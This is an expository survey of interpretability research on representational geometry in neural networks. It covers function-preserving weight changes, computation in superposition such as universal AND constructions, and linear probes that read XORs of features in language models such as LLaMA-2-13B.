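f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ·σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

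where σ is the nonlinear function and aⱼ holds the output weights of neuron j. They describe the geometry by the similarity matrix, which contains the inner product of the hidden activation vectors for every pair of inputs. To compare two networks, they correlate the entries above the diagonal.

They catalogue the known changes to the weights that preserve the function exactly, and prove that all of them affect the hidden activations through three operations and their inverses:

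- Addition introduces neurons with no net effect on the output, for example because their output weights are zero.
- Duplication copies a neuron and divides its output weights among the copies.
- Scaling multiplies a neuron's activation by a constant and its output weights by the inverse. For ReLU the constant can be any positive number.

The similarity matrix is a sum with one term per neuron, and scaling a neuron's activation by α multiplies its term by α². A neuron can therefore dominate the geometry without affecting the output.

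Theiss and colleagues' main example is XOR with inputs x₁ and x₂ equal to −1 or 1, where the correct answer is "yes" if the signs differ. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU neurons from random starting weights, and 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². These fell into six types, in two families of three. The output depends only on the difference x₂ − x₁ in one family and only on the sum x₁ + x₂ in the other. All six types classify the four inputs correctly, but they compute different functions elsewhere in the plane. Theiss and colleagues report that similarity matrices from opposite families are nearly uncorrelated.

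Their closed-form weights make this easy to check. With u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2 and s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, take one network from each family:

Difference network: 2·ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2

Sum network: ReLU(s + √2) − 2·ReLU(s) − 1/√2

Widening the difference network with an idle neuron, 3·ReLU(s + √2), whose output weight is zero, does not change the function it computes. The table gives the inner products of the hidden activation vectors.

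| Pair of inputs | Difference network | Sum network | Difference network with idle neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 40 |

The geometries of the difference and sum networks have a correlation of −0.03. Adding an idle neuron to the difference network changes its geometry, which then has a correlation of only 0.08 with the original and 0.99 with that of the sum network. Grouping networks by geometric similarity would therefore place the widened network with the sum network, which computes a different function, rather than with the original difference network, which computes the same one.

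Theiss and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for wide ReLU networks. For a fixed function and a fixed reference geometry, the range of possible correlations grows with every added neuron, up to limits that do not depend on the function. If the vectors (x, 1) are linearly independent across the inputs x, the range extends from −1 to 1. With 100 such inputs, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough for this full range. The catalogue of changes may be incomplete, in which case the true freedom is greater.

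### From similar responses to angles between concepts

A similarity matrix compares responses to whole inputs, while the inference from static geometry uses angles between concept vectors. The two are closely linked if features add. Suppose that h = h₀ + a·v_A + b·v_B, and let K(A, B) be the inner product of the activation vector for an input with only A and the one for an input with only B. Then

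v_A·v_B = K(A, B) − K(A, neither) − K(neither, B) + K(neither, neither)

and the same formula with A in both places gives the squared length of v_A. More generally, if h₀ is zero and each column of a matrix F lists the features of one input, the similarity matrix is FᵀWᵀWF. When the features of the inputs stay fixed, the similarities can change only if the lengths of the concept vectors or the angles between them change.

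An earlier paper, *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025), analyses two-layer linear networks, W₂W₁x, in which features add exactly. If each input coordinate is a feature, the columns of W₁ are the concept vectors. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ preserves the output for any invertible Q, which is the change of coordinates from the start of this section. The paper also characterises the further freedom that arises when some input directions are irrelevant or never occur in the data. To illustrate how much freedom there is, Braun and colleagues took a network that places items in a hierarchy and arranged its hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. Its outputs remained correct, but the similarity matrix no longer reflected the hierarchy.

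They found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits. After they altered its weights, the activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same, though the exact outputs may have changed. In a separate test, they removed the task structure from the similarity matrix while preserving the network's function exactly.

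The features x₁ and x₂ do not add in the hidden layer of the XOR networks, so the formula above does not apply there. But one can still compute difference-of-means vectors for "x₁ is positive" and "x₂ is positive". In the difference network, these vectors are 180 degrees apart. With the idle neuron, they are 41 degrees apart, and changing that neuron's factor from 3 to 1.12 makes the angle 90 degrees. The network computes the same XOR function at all three angles.

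### When minimum norm restores a unique geometry

Idle neurons and inflated activations are wasteful, so a network under pressure to be efficient might avoid them. Both papers develop this reply. Braun and colleagues consider linear networks that fit the data optimally while minimising either the sum of all squared weights or the sum of squared hidden activations and squared output weights. Minimising either sum leaves a single similarity matrix, which the training data fully determine. But the two sums generally give different matrices, so the most efficient geometry depends on which sum is minimised.

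Robustness to noise can have the same effect, but only for some kinds of noise. If small, suitably scaled random errors affect the weights, the networks with the lowest expected loss are exactly those that minimise the activations and output weights. In the digit classifiers, scaled, duplicated and idle neurons all made the network more sensitive to weight noise, although duplication did less harm because the errors partly averaged out. If the errors affect the inputs instead, the best networks still have almost arbitrary geometries. Good performance on new data does not fix the geometry either.

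For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues minimise the sum of squared weights among all networks that their three operations connect. Essential neurons are those whose nonlinear contributions do not cancel. If they can reproduce the whole function at the given width, every minimum-norm network consists only of essential neurons, and each one affects the similarity matrix in proportion to its contribution to the output. If a linear independence condition also holds, the matrix is unique and the same at every larger width. All six XOR types satisfy these conditions. In the widened difference network, minimising the norm would set the idle neuron's weights to zero and remove the apparent resemblance to the sum network.

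Without the condition on essential neurons, minimizing the weight norm may not select a single geometry. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four ReLU neurons that read a point on a circle along directions 90 degrees apart. If all four read vectors are rotated together and the output weights are rotated to match, the network still recovers the point exactly. But the angle between the activation vectors for two points a quarter-turn apart varies between 60 and 90 degrees, depending on the rotation. All these networks have the same total weight norm, and no ReLU layer that reproduces every point of the plane can have a smaller one. The theorem does not cover them because the nonlinear contributions of opposite neurons cancel.

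Uniqueness also holds only for a given function, and more than one function may solve the same task. The minimum-norm versions of the difference and sum networks still have a correlation of −0.03. Comparing norms across the six types would not help choose between the families either, because flipping the signs of x₁ and of the output turns any member of one family into a member of the other with the same norm.

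Neither paper shows that trained language models meet these conditions. The proofs concern networks with one hidden layer at an exact minimum of the norm, while language models have many layers, attention and normalisation. Braun and colleagues note that their analysis ignores how training would reach such a solution, although a preference for low norms fits what other researchers have found about gradient descent. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's geometry is a fact about that model, whatever other geometries were possible, but argue that researchers must show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs before they attribute it to anything more general.

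Even if the geometry were unique, we could not infer from its angles how the network later combines the features. The theorem for ReLU networks determines the geometry of the hidden layer, where the neurons have already combined the features. It takes the previous layer as given, including the angle between French and dogs in that layer. The hidden geometry also does not depend on the sign of the output weights. In the earlier two-neuron circuit for AND, OR and XOR, the output weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the same minimum-norm geometry in the hidden layer, but interaction terms of 1 and −1 respectively.

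## When features outnumber dimensions: computing in superposition

The circuits for two features used read vectors that return one feature and ignore the other exactly. Such vectors exist for larger sets too, but only if the concept vectors are linearly independent, and d dimensions hold at most d independent vectors. Superposition has m > d features. Reading all of them exactly would require M = VᵀW, the matrix of inner products between read vectors and concept vectors, to be the m × m identity matrix. This is impossible because the identity matrix has rank m and the rank of M is at most d.

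Shi and colleagues show that if m features in d dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, even the best linear readings leave at least 1 − d/m of that variance unexplained on average. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is 90%. Computation is still possible because only a few features are active on any one input, and because a nonlinear function can filter out small errors.

### Ten other features in a thousand dimensions

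Suppose the concept vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The typical cosine between two of them is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Features A and B have the vectors u and v, and a neuron for A AND B computes their sum by using u + v as its input weights. Ten other features are active at the same time.

Each of the ten, with concept vector w, adds (u + v)·w to the reading. This contribution averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(2/1000), or 0.045. Because the contributions have random signs and partly cancel, the total grows with the square root of their number:

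√(2 · 10/1000) ≈ 0.14

The reading is near 2 if both A and B are present and near 1 if only one is, so a threshold of 1.5 leaves a margin of 0.5 on either side, or about 3.5 standard deviations. When only one feature is present, the reading exceeds the threshold in about 1 in 5,000 cases. The earlier example with random noise of 0.1 at 90 degrees had the same error rate, since ten active features in random directions act like noise of √(10/1000) = 0.1 in every direction. The cosine between u and v matters little here because it only multiplies the reading by 1 + cos θ, which the weights can undo.

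Linear readings lose 90% of the variance, but a threshold can still separate present features from absent ones. If 10 of 10,000 features are active at a time, each is present with probability 0.001, so its variance is also about 0.001. Reading a feature along its own concept vector gives an error variance of 0.01, so always guessing "absent" would give a smaller squared error. But the reading is still close to 1 when the feature is present and close to 0 when it is absent, and a threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations from both.

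For any particular twelve active features, exact read vectors almost certainly exist, since twelve random vectors in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent. But the active features change from input to input while the weights stay the same. According to Shi and colleagues, a decoder that identifies the active features separately for each input needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number of active features. A single linear map that must be accurate on every sparse input needs nearly the square of that number. Both figures leave out logarithmic factors.

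An error rate that is tolerable for one neuron may be too high for a whole layer. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) uses the same estimate of interference to work out how many dimensions a network needs if every pair of features has its own AND neuron. With 10 of 10,000 features active, there are 45 pairs with both features present and 99,900 pairs with exactly one. When only one feature of a pair is present, the pair's neuron has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of crossing the threshold, so the layer produces about 14 false ANDs alongside the 45 true ones. Doubling the dimensions to 2,000 would reduce this to about one false AND in every 70 inputs.

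These figures apply when the active features are unrelated to the directions. In the worst case, all the contributions have the same sign. If no cosine exceeds μ in absolute value, ten other features can shift the reading of A and B by at most 20μ, which is below the margin of 0.5 if μ is below 0.025. But the Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review, implies that some pair among 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions must have a cosine of at least 0.030 in absolute value. So this argument doesn't prove that the answer is correct on every input, even for the best possible arrangement.

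*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyses a decoder that reads each feature along its own concept vector, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. If the active features are random and the concept vectors are evenly spread with low cosines, the decoder recovers up to order d/log m active features with high probability, where m is the number of features and d the number of dimensions. For the worst case, the paper gives a computable test of how many active features a set of concept vectors allows. When the vectors are evenly spread and every pair has the same absolute cosine, that cosine determines the worst-case limit exactly.

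### Readings with a guaranteed margin

How well a network can compute with its readings depends on how large their errors can be, so Hänni and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong sense of "linearly represented". In the weak sense, the usual one, some read vector gives a higher value on every input with the feature than on any input without it, but the gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small. In the strong sense, the ε-linear representation defined earlier, the reading (including any constant) is within ε of the feature's value on every input.

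The strong version composes because its errors are bounded. If the readings of A and B are each off by less than ε, their sum p is off by less than 2ε. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so ReLU(p − 1) is within 2ε of A AND B. The result is again a feature with a guaranteed margin, so the next layer can use it in the same way.

Weakly represented features have no such guarantee, so only the strong sense is of much use in superposition. Even where a layer can compute the AND of weakly represented features, as in the earlier example of the square, the result keeps the smallest gaps in the original readings. If an input is only 0.01 above the threshold, interference of 0.14 can easily push it below.

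Even then, errors can build up. If the limit on the error doubles at each layer, an initial error of 0.01 may reach 0.64 after six layers, which exceeds the margin of 0.5. A deep network therefore needs a way to reduce the errors in its features between steps.

### Computing every AND at once

The main task in Hänni and colleagues' paper is universal AND. Given m features, of which at most s are active, one layer of ReLU neurons must make the AND of every pair ε-linearly readable. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so assigning one neuron to each would take almost 50 million neurons for 10,000 features. Their alternative shares the neurons among the pairs. In its simplest form, each feature arrives on an input line of its own, with no superposition yet:

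1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 for the inputs in the subset and 0 for the rest.
2. Give each neuron a bias of −1. It now outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if there are none.
3. To read A AND B, find all neurons whose subsets contain both A and B, and average their outputs.

If A and B are both active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only A is active, a neuron outputs zero unless its subset contains another active input. This is rare because few inputs are active at once, and averaging the neurons' outputs keeps the few exceptions from having much effect on the result.

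For example, suppose a network has 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and a connection probability of 0.05, with three inputs active at a time. There are 499,500 pairs of inputs, and each pair shares about 25 neurons. The reading for a pair averages 1.05 when both members are active, 0.10 when one is, and less than 0.01 when neither is. A threshold of 0.5 separates the first case well from the other two, although the network has only one neuron for every 50 pairs.

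Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features and very large m, the required number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of log m, divided by ε². Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features. That is less than the 500 billion pairs of features, but dividing by ε² raises it to 2.5 trillion when ε is 0.1, so the required number of neurons would exceed the number of pairs unless the unstated constant is small.

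All the concept vectors in this network are perpendicular to each other, and the hidden layer processes every pair the same way. A later layer's output weights select A AND B rather than A AND C by averaging one group of neurons instead of another.

### When the inputs are also in superposition

Hänni and colleagues then represent the m features as nearly orthogonal vectors in d dimensions, with d neurons in the layer. Each concept vector also serves as its own read vector, and the new input weights are the old ones multiplied by the matrix of read vectors. Each neuron still sums the features in its subset, but it now also sums the errors in reading them, including the errors for features that are absent from the input.

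The paper gives two different widths for this network. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about m^(2/3) neurons are enough according to the abstract, while the width in Theorem 2 is about √m/ε². For a million features and a fixed ε, that is the difference between 10,000 and 1,000 neurons. The only explanation in the proof sketch of Theorem 2 is that careful tracking of the errors leads to √m. The appendix derives the same figure from a more general theorem about selected pairs, but the printed steps don't visibly produce it.

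A rough estimate of the errors supports the abstract's figure for this construction. Every pair must share some neurons, so the connection probability has to be at least about 1/√d, and each neuron then reads about m/√d features. With few features active, each reading is off by about 1/√d. If these errors have random signs, their total at one neuron is about

√(m/√d) · 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4)

This total must be well below 1, so d must be larger than m^(2/3). With a million features and 1,000 neurons, it would be about 5.6, far more than the signal.

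Whichever width is right, Theorem 2 states only that a suitable encoding exists, so its proof can use concept vectors chosen to be nearly orthogonal. The proof doesn't show that a network can compute every AND from an arbitrary set of directions. If the French and Spanish vectors have a cosine of 0.9, projecting onto the French vector gives 0.9 on Spanish text, and the proof no longer applies. Almost any angle would work for two independent features, but for thousands of features in fewer dimensions, only some sets of angles permit the computation.

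To chain many such layers, the paper adds error-correction layers. Each one reads every feature and writes +1 or −1 for it into a small random set of neurons. It then rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function made of ReLUs. The staircase is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so errors smaller than that disappear. As before, each neuron adds up errors from many features, which limits m to about d^(3/2). With these layers, a network of width about m^(2/3) can imitate a sparse logical circuit with m features per layer for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. The network needs two layers for each layer of the circuit.

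### Layers with random weights

The subsets in the construction are random, and Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer doesn't need any design at all. In such a layer, every neuron has independent, normally distributed input weights and no bias. You can read A AND B by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign, subtracting the outputs of the neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and rescaling the result.

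When A is the only active feature, a neuron's output depends only on its weight for A, so both groups have the same average output (0.40 if the weights have a standard deviation of 1) and the difference is zero. When A and B are both active, their weights reinforce each other in the first group and oppose each other in the second, and the averages become 0.80 and 0.33. Other active features add noise and shrink the difference, but it can still be detected with enough neurons.

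The paper extends this to inputs in superposition. For layers with exactly s active features, m can be any fixed power of d, and the error still falls roughly as 1/√d. When m = d², the width is √m, so the smaller of the two figures is probably attainable. This construction uses dense random weights, where every neuron takes input from every feature, instead of the sparse subsets in the proof of Theorem 2.

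### Computing a chosen list of pairs

Universal AND provides the AND of every pair of features, so the network doesn't have to select particular pairs. Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* studies networks that must compute a particular list of N ANDs, with inputs and outputs both in superposition. Storing N features takes only about log N dimensions if few are active at once, but computing them takes far more. The parameters have to specify the list, which requires on the order of N·log N bits, as in the counting argument for n different ANDs above. A fixed number of layers with n neurons each has about n² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(N·log N). Leaving out constants, 1,000 neurons can compute at most about 100,000 features.

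Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit. With about √N·log N neurons and a constant number of layers, these networks compute any list exactly if at most two features are active. If up to v features are active, the number of neurons needed rises by a factor of order v·2^v·log m. For v = 10, v·2^v alone is 10,240.

The lower bound is consistent with the smaller networks for universal AND. As Shi and colleagues explain, it applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list, while "all pairs" is a single fixed task. The universal AND results also don't count the weights that later read out the pairs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes that Hänni and colleagues use approximate linear readings and reach circuits of width about d^(3/2), while Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage and reach nearly d².

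In the simplest case of Adler and Shavit's construction, each feature belongs to at most one AND. Each input feature's code is a random set of neurons, chosen without regard to which ANDs the network will compute. The next weight matrix decodes the features and gives both inputs of each AND the same new random code. With a bias of −1, the ReLU leaves a signal on the shared code only if both inputs are active. Averaging and thresholding then remove the remaining noise.

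The angle between two concept vectors at the input therefore does not indicate whether the network will combine them. After multiplication by the weight matrix, just before the ReLU, the vectors of the two features in each AND both contain that AND's code, plus different noise because the decoding is approximate. If the noise is small enough, the angles at that point would identify the right pairs, but those angles already depend on the next layer's weights. According to Adler and Shavit, *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* later found the same routing in small networks trained by gradient descent. For features that take part in many ANDs, the construction gives each input its own code instead of a shared one, as in the random-subset network.

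### What a small network learned

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on universal AND to see which solution they would learn. The main network had 100 inputs, exactly three of them active in each example, and 1,000 hidden neurons. A linear readout had to produce all 4,950 pairwise ANDs. Each input had its own dimension, so the inputs were not in superposition and the experiment tests only whether pairs can share neurons.

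The network did learn to share neurons, but every neuron responded to every input and contributed to every output, instead of each input using a sparse subset. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, according to which weight they give each input. The table shows the output of each class with a bias of 0.05, ignoring other active inputs.

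| Class | Weight for input 1 | Weight for input 2 | Share of neurons | Neither active | Only 1 | Only 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows of outputs are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of the class averages can produce any function of the two inputs. Newgas gives the weights for AND, for a single input and for XOR. The printed formula for input 1 swaps B1 and B2, so it returns input 2 when checked against the table. The next table uses the corrected formula. Its last column gives the length of each read vector over 1,000 neurons, which determines how strongly independent noise in the neurons affects the reading.

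| Function | A | B1 | B2 | C | Length of read vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 | 0.52 |
| Input 1 AND input 2 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Input 1 XOR input 2 | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 | 1.82 |

XOR can be read from the same layer, but less robustly, which matters for the probes in the next section. Its read vector must be about 3.5 times as long as the one for a single input, partly because XOR relies heavily on class C, which has only about 60 neurons.

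A single neuron is almost useless in this circuit because one other active input shifts its value by 0.1 or −0.25, as much as the differences in the first table. The circuit works only because the readout averages over many neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of the result falls as s²/d, compared with roughly s/√d for Hänni and colleagues' sparse subsets, so dense weights are better when few inputs are active. The analysis relies on approximations, but the training results agree with it. The network kept its dense circuit even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own.

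Training often failed to find this solution when ten or more inputs were active, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. Some networks instead learned to output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. The interaction term of that output is zero, so each input's effect didn't depend on the other. These networks had the same perpendicular inputs as the networks that found the solution.

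Other attempts to train networks to compute more functions than they have neurons have had mixed results. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons that seemed to apply ReLU to 100 features better than a network that handled only half of them. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the network's embedding had added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, trained with a fourth-power loss, is more convincing. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

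### An error budget for all pairs

Angles matter in all of these networks because they determine the interference. In Hänni and colleagues' theorem on random layers, the bound on the error has three terms, one of which is the number of active features times the largest cosine between any two concept vectors. The bound is the same for every pair of features, so the guarantee that a pair's AND is available holds for all pairs or for none, depending on whether the cosines are small enough for the number of active features.

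The angle that matters for a particular AND is usually not the one between its two inputs. Suppose A and B are perpendicular, and each has a cosine of 0.3 with a third feature, C. When A and C are active without B, C raises the combined reading of A and B from 1 to 1.6, which is above the neuron's threshold of 1.5. The neuron then fires as if B were present. Whether this is a problem depends on how often A and C occur together, but the cosine between A and B, which the inference from static geometry relies on, is 0 however often they do.

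A good set of angles is also not specific to any particular choice of pairs. There are more than 10^17,000 ways to divide 10,000 features into 5,000 pairs. In Adler and Shavit's simplest construction, the same random encoding of the inputs works for all of these divisions if the network is large enough, and only the later weights differ.

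## Conjunctions and XORs that a linear probe can read

In the universal AND networks, one layer made every pairwise combination available, and later weights determined which ones were used. Language models may contain something similar, since linear probes can read combinations of features that have no apparent use to the model. The strength of this evidence depends on the relative positions of four activation vectors.

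### Four activation vectors

Two features give four cases: neither, A alone, B alone and both. Their activation vectors are

h₀, h₀ + v_A, h₀ + v_B, h₀ + v_A + v_B + δ

where δ is the difference between the actual vector for "both" and the sum of the separate effects. It is the interaction term from the first section, taken for the whole activation vector instead of a single number.

If δ is zero, the four points form a parallelogram. A linear probe divides the space with a flat boundary, so it can read a function of A and B if some boundary has all the 1s on one side and all the 0s on the other. Such a boundary exists for 14 of the 16 logical functions. Two of these are constant, four depend on only one feature, and eight, including AND and OR, give one corner a different value from the other three. No flat boundary works for XOR or its negation, because the 1s lie at the ends of one diagonal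 and the 0s at the ends of the other, and the diagonals cross.

A linear probe can read the AND of two concepts at almost any angle between their vectors, as long as the four groups of activations (both concepts present, only the first, only the second, or neither) are compact. A probe could detect "French text about dogs" with perfect accuracy even if no part of the network has combined French with dogs.

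If δ lies in the plane of the parallelogram, making XOR readable makes another function unreadable. Suppose v_A is (1, 0), v_B is (0, 1), and the point for "both" is at (0.3, 0.3) instead of (1, 1). XOR is now readable, because the coordinates add up to 1 when exactly one feature is present and to at most 0.6 otherwise. But AND is no longer readable, because the point for "both" lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. If δ points out of the plane, the four points are the corners of a tetrahedron, and all 16 functions are readable.

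A small δ is enough. Let v_A and v_B be perpendicular with length 1, let δ have length s and be perpendicular to both, and let e be the unit vector along δ. Since e·(h − h₀) = s·ab, the XOR is

a + b − 2ab = (v_A + v_B − (2/s)·e)·(h − h₀)

The margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, is 0.5 divided by the length of the read vector, or about s/4. For s = 0.1 the margin is 0.025, compared with 0.5 for a probe that reads A alone. If random noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction, the XOR probe is wrong about once in 160 cases. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the XOR probe is wrong 40% of the time, while the probe for A has a margin of five standard deviations.

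The angle between v_A and v_B has almost no effect on this margin. With the same δ, the margin is 0.025 at 10 degrees and 0.022 at 170 degrees.

If a linear probe reads A XOR B correctly on every example, its boundary also separates the average activations for the four combinations of A and B by their XOR, so these averages can't form a parallelogram. Unless the four groups differ in some other way that tracks the XOR, a step before the probed layer must have responded jointly to A and B. The probe doesn't show whether any later step uses the result.

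### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Newgas credits Sam Marks with observing that XOR directions are common in language models. In January 2024, Marks set out to refute the suggestion that a model that linearly represents two features will often linearly represent their XOR too, but his experiments supported it.

Marks used about 1,500 statements, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and about 1,500 negated ones. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He ran the inputs through LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the residual stream at layer 14 over the final token, which was always the full stop. He then trained logistic regression probes on 80% of the data.

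The probes for XORs were perfect or nearly perfect on the remaining 20%. Testing on new examples was essential because the activation vectors have 5,120 entries and Marks trained on only about 2,400 examples, so a probe could have fitted almost any labelling of the training set. The success with the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was the most puzzling, because the model has no obvious reason to compute it. Marks found the same when he moved the names to the end of the statement, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

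An accuracy of 75% would not have been surprising, because a probe for A OR B matches XOR in three of the four cases. In one variation, Marks removed this shortcut by centring the negated statements and the other statements separately, so that a probe could no longer read "not". The XORs of "not" with "Alice" and with truth remained readable. If A is "begins with Alice" and B is "contains not", subtracting each group's mean leaves the points ±v_A/2 for statements without "not" and ±(v_A + δ)/2 for statements with it. If δ were zero, the two pairs would coincide, and an XOR probe would do no better than chance.

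As a control, Marks shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight arrays, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the sizes of the weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled network, since each word always has the same embedding, but the probe for their XOR did not beat the baseline of 0.75. So having many dimensions is not enough to make XOR readable.

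Some accuracies in the shuffled network were far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the dataset was small. If too many true statements about India land in the training set, too many false ones are left for the test set, and a probe that has learned to label statements about India as "true" does worse than chance. Marks repeated the comparison with 10,000 generated inputs to check for this problem.

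The XOR directions also accounted for little of the variation in the activations, as they would if δ were small. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. "Not" lay roughly along the first component and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

### Where the interaction might come from

Marks and the researchers who responded to him proposed several mutually compatible explanations. The simplest is that the network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Attention heads could cause this, since each head divides a fixed total weight among the tokens it reads. Suppose "Alice" and "not" each get as much weight as all the remaining tokens combined. The weight on "Alice" is then 1/2 without "not" and 1/3 with it, so adding "not" makes the head write a third less of its vector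 for "Alice".

That head alone would not make XOR readable, because it changes only the amounts of two vectors. All four points stay in one plane, where they still form a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. XOR becomes readable if a second head also writes "Alice" along a different vector and at constant strength, because δ then no longer lies in the plane of v_A and v_B. If this explanation is right, δ should be small and should grow when features share more heads and neurons, and XORs of three or more features should have weaker signals. The low variance that Marks found fits this explanation.

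Marks gave the most weight to an explanation based on correlated features. Detecting "Michael" together with "Jordan" is useful to a model, and such a detector supplies the product ab that XOR needs. There is probably no detector for "Alice" together with "not", but many useful features may each respond a little to the combination, and a probe can add up their responses. This would explain why the shuffled network, which has no useful features, failed. It also implies that XORs will be much more readable for some pairs than for others. But near-perfect accuracy would require either many such features or a few with very little noise, and Marks thought either would be surprising for arbitrary pairs.

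XORs might also be useful in themselves. If A, B and A XOR B have independent directions, a later layer can compute any logical function of A and B with a linear map. The XOR of truth and "not" is also the truth value of the statement without the "not", which a model presumably has to retrieve before it can take account of the negation. For example, "The city of Chicago is not in the United States" is false and contains "not", so the XOR is 1, matching the truth of "The city of Chicago is in the United States". Any one of these three features is the XOR of the other two, so which one we call the "combination" is only a matter of labelling.

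Nothing similar applies to "Alice" and "not", or to "true" and "banana". A possible explanation for these pairs is that early layers compute many combinations indiscriminately, and later layers use the ones relevant to the text. If so, XORs without a use should be rarer in networks trained towards sparse or compressed representations, and deleting them should impair learning from examples in the prompt.

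Training can produce features that don't help to predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, distinguish three ways in which a feature at one position can arise. It may help to predict the next token, it may be used by later positions through attention, or it may arise because the same weights compute something useful at other positions. In a transformer trained on Othello, the representations of squares that didn't affect the legal next moves came mainly from the shared weights, with a smaller contribution from later positions. An XOR that doesn't help to predict the next token could arise in the same way. But it would have to be useful at some position, and it is hard to think of a position where the XOR of "true" and "banana" would be useful.

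The last explanation is redundancy. Fabien Roger passed vectors of random +1 and −1 entries through ten untrained ReLU MLPs with skip connections. A linear probe could not read XORs of two entries when all the entries were independent, but it could when the vector consisted of many copies of a shorter one. This is probably because copying the entries is equivalent to adding neurons. If each feature appears k times, a neuron with random weights multiplies the feature by the sum of k weights, which is also a random weight. The first layer therefore acts like one with k times as many neurons per feature, and a probe can average out more of the noise. Newgas similarly found that a random, frozen first layer with 10,000 neurons for 100 inputs supported much the same readout of ANDs as a trained one.

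If redundancy makes XORs readable, they should be easiest to read where a wide layer represents inputs that differ in few respects. Marks's city statements are such inputs, since they all follow nearly the same template. Roger thought that transformers are often redundant but perhaps not enough to make XORs readable, and the failure in the shuffled network supports his doubt.

### Other pairs and other models

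Two attempts to extend the finding gave weaker results. One researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon reviews, using 100,000 examples and a different language model. Probes for the name and for the sentiment of the review each exceeded 90%, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%, which a probe that computes OR would also reach. The researcher called this result preliminary. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, another group found an XOR accuracy above 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training. Both results are informal, but they suggest that whether a linear probe can read an XOR depends on the model and on how varied the text is.

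A probe may be unable to read even an XOR that the network needs until the layer that computes it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained small transformers on Rule 150, a cellular automaton in which each new cell is the XOR of three neighbouring cells. After the first layer, probes could partly read the neighbouring cells, but their accuracy on the XOR was at chance. After the second layer, it was 98.4%. Removing the second layer's contribution reduced the model's own accuracy by 100%.

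Truth and negation are the best-studied pair. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled the activation vector of a statement about a given topic as

μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the mean for that set of statements, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction that reverses under negation. The product τ·p depends only on whether the two signs agree, so it is an XOR in another notation, and the interaction term δ is 4·t_P. Bürger and colleagues found this structure in six models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families.

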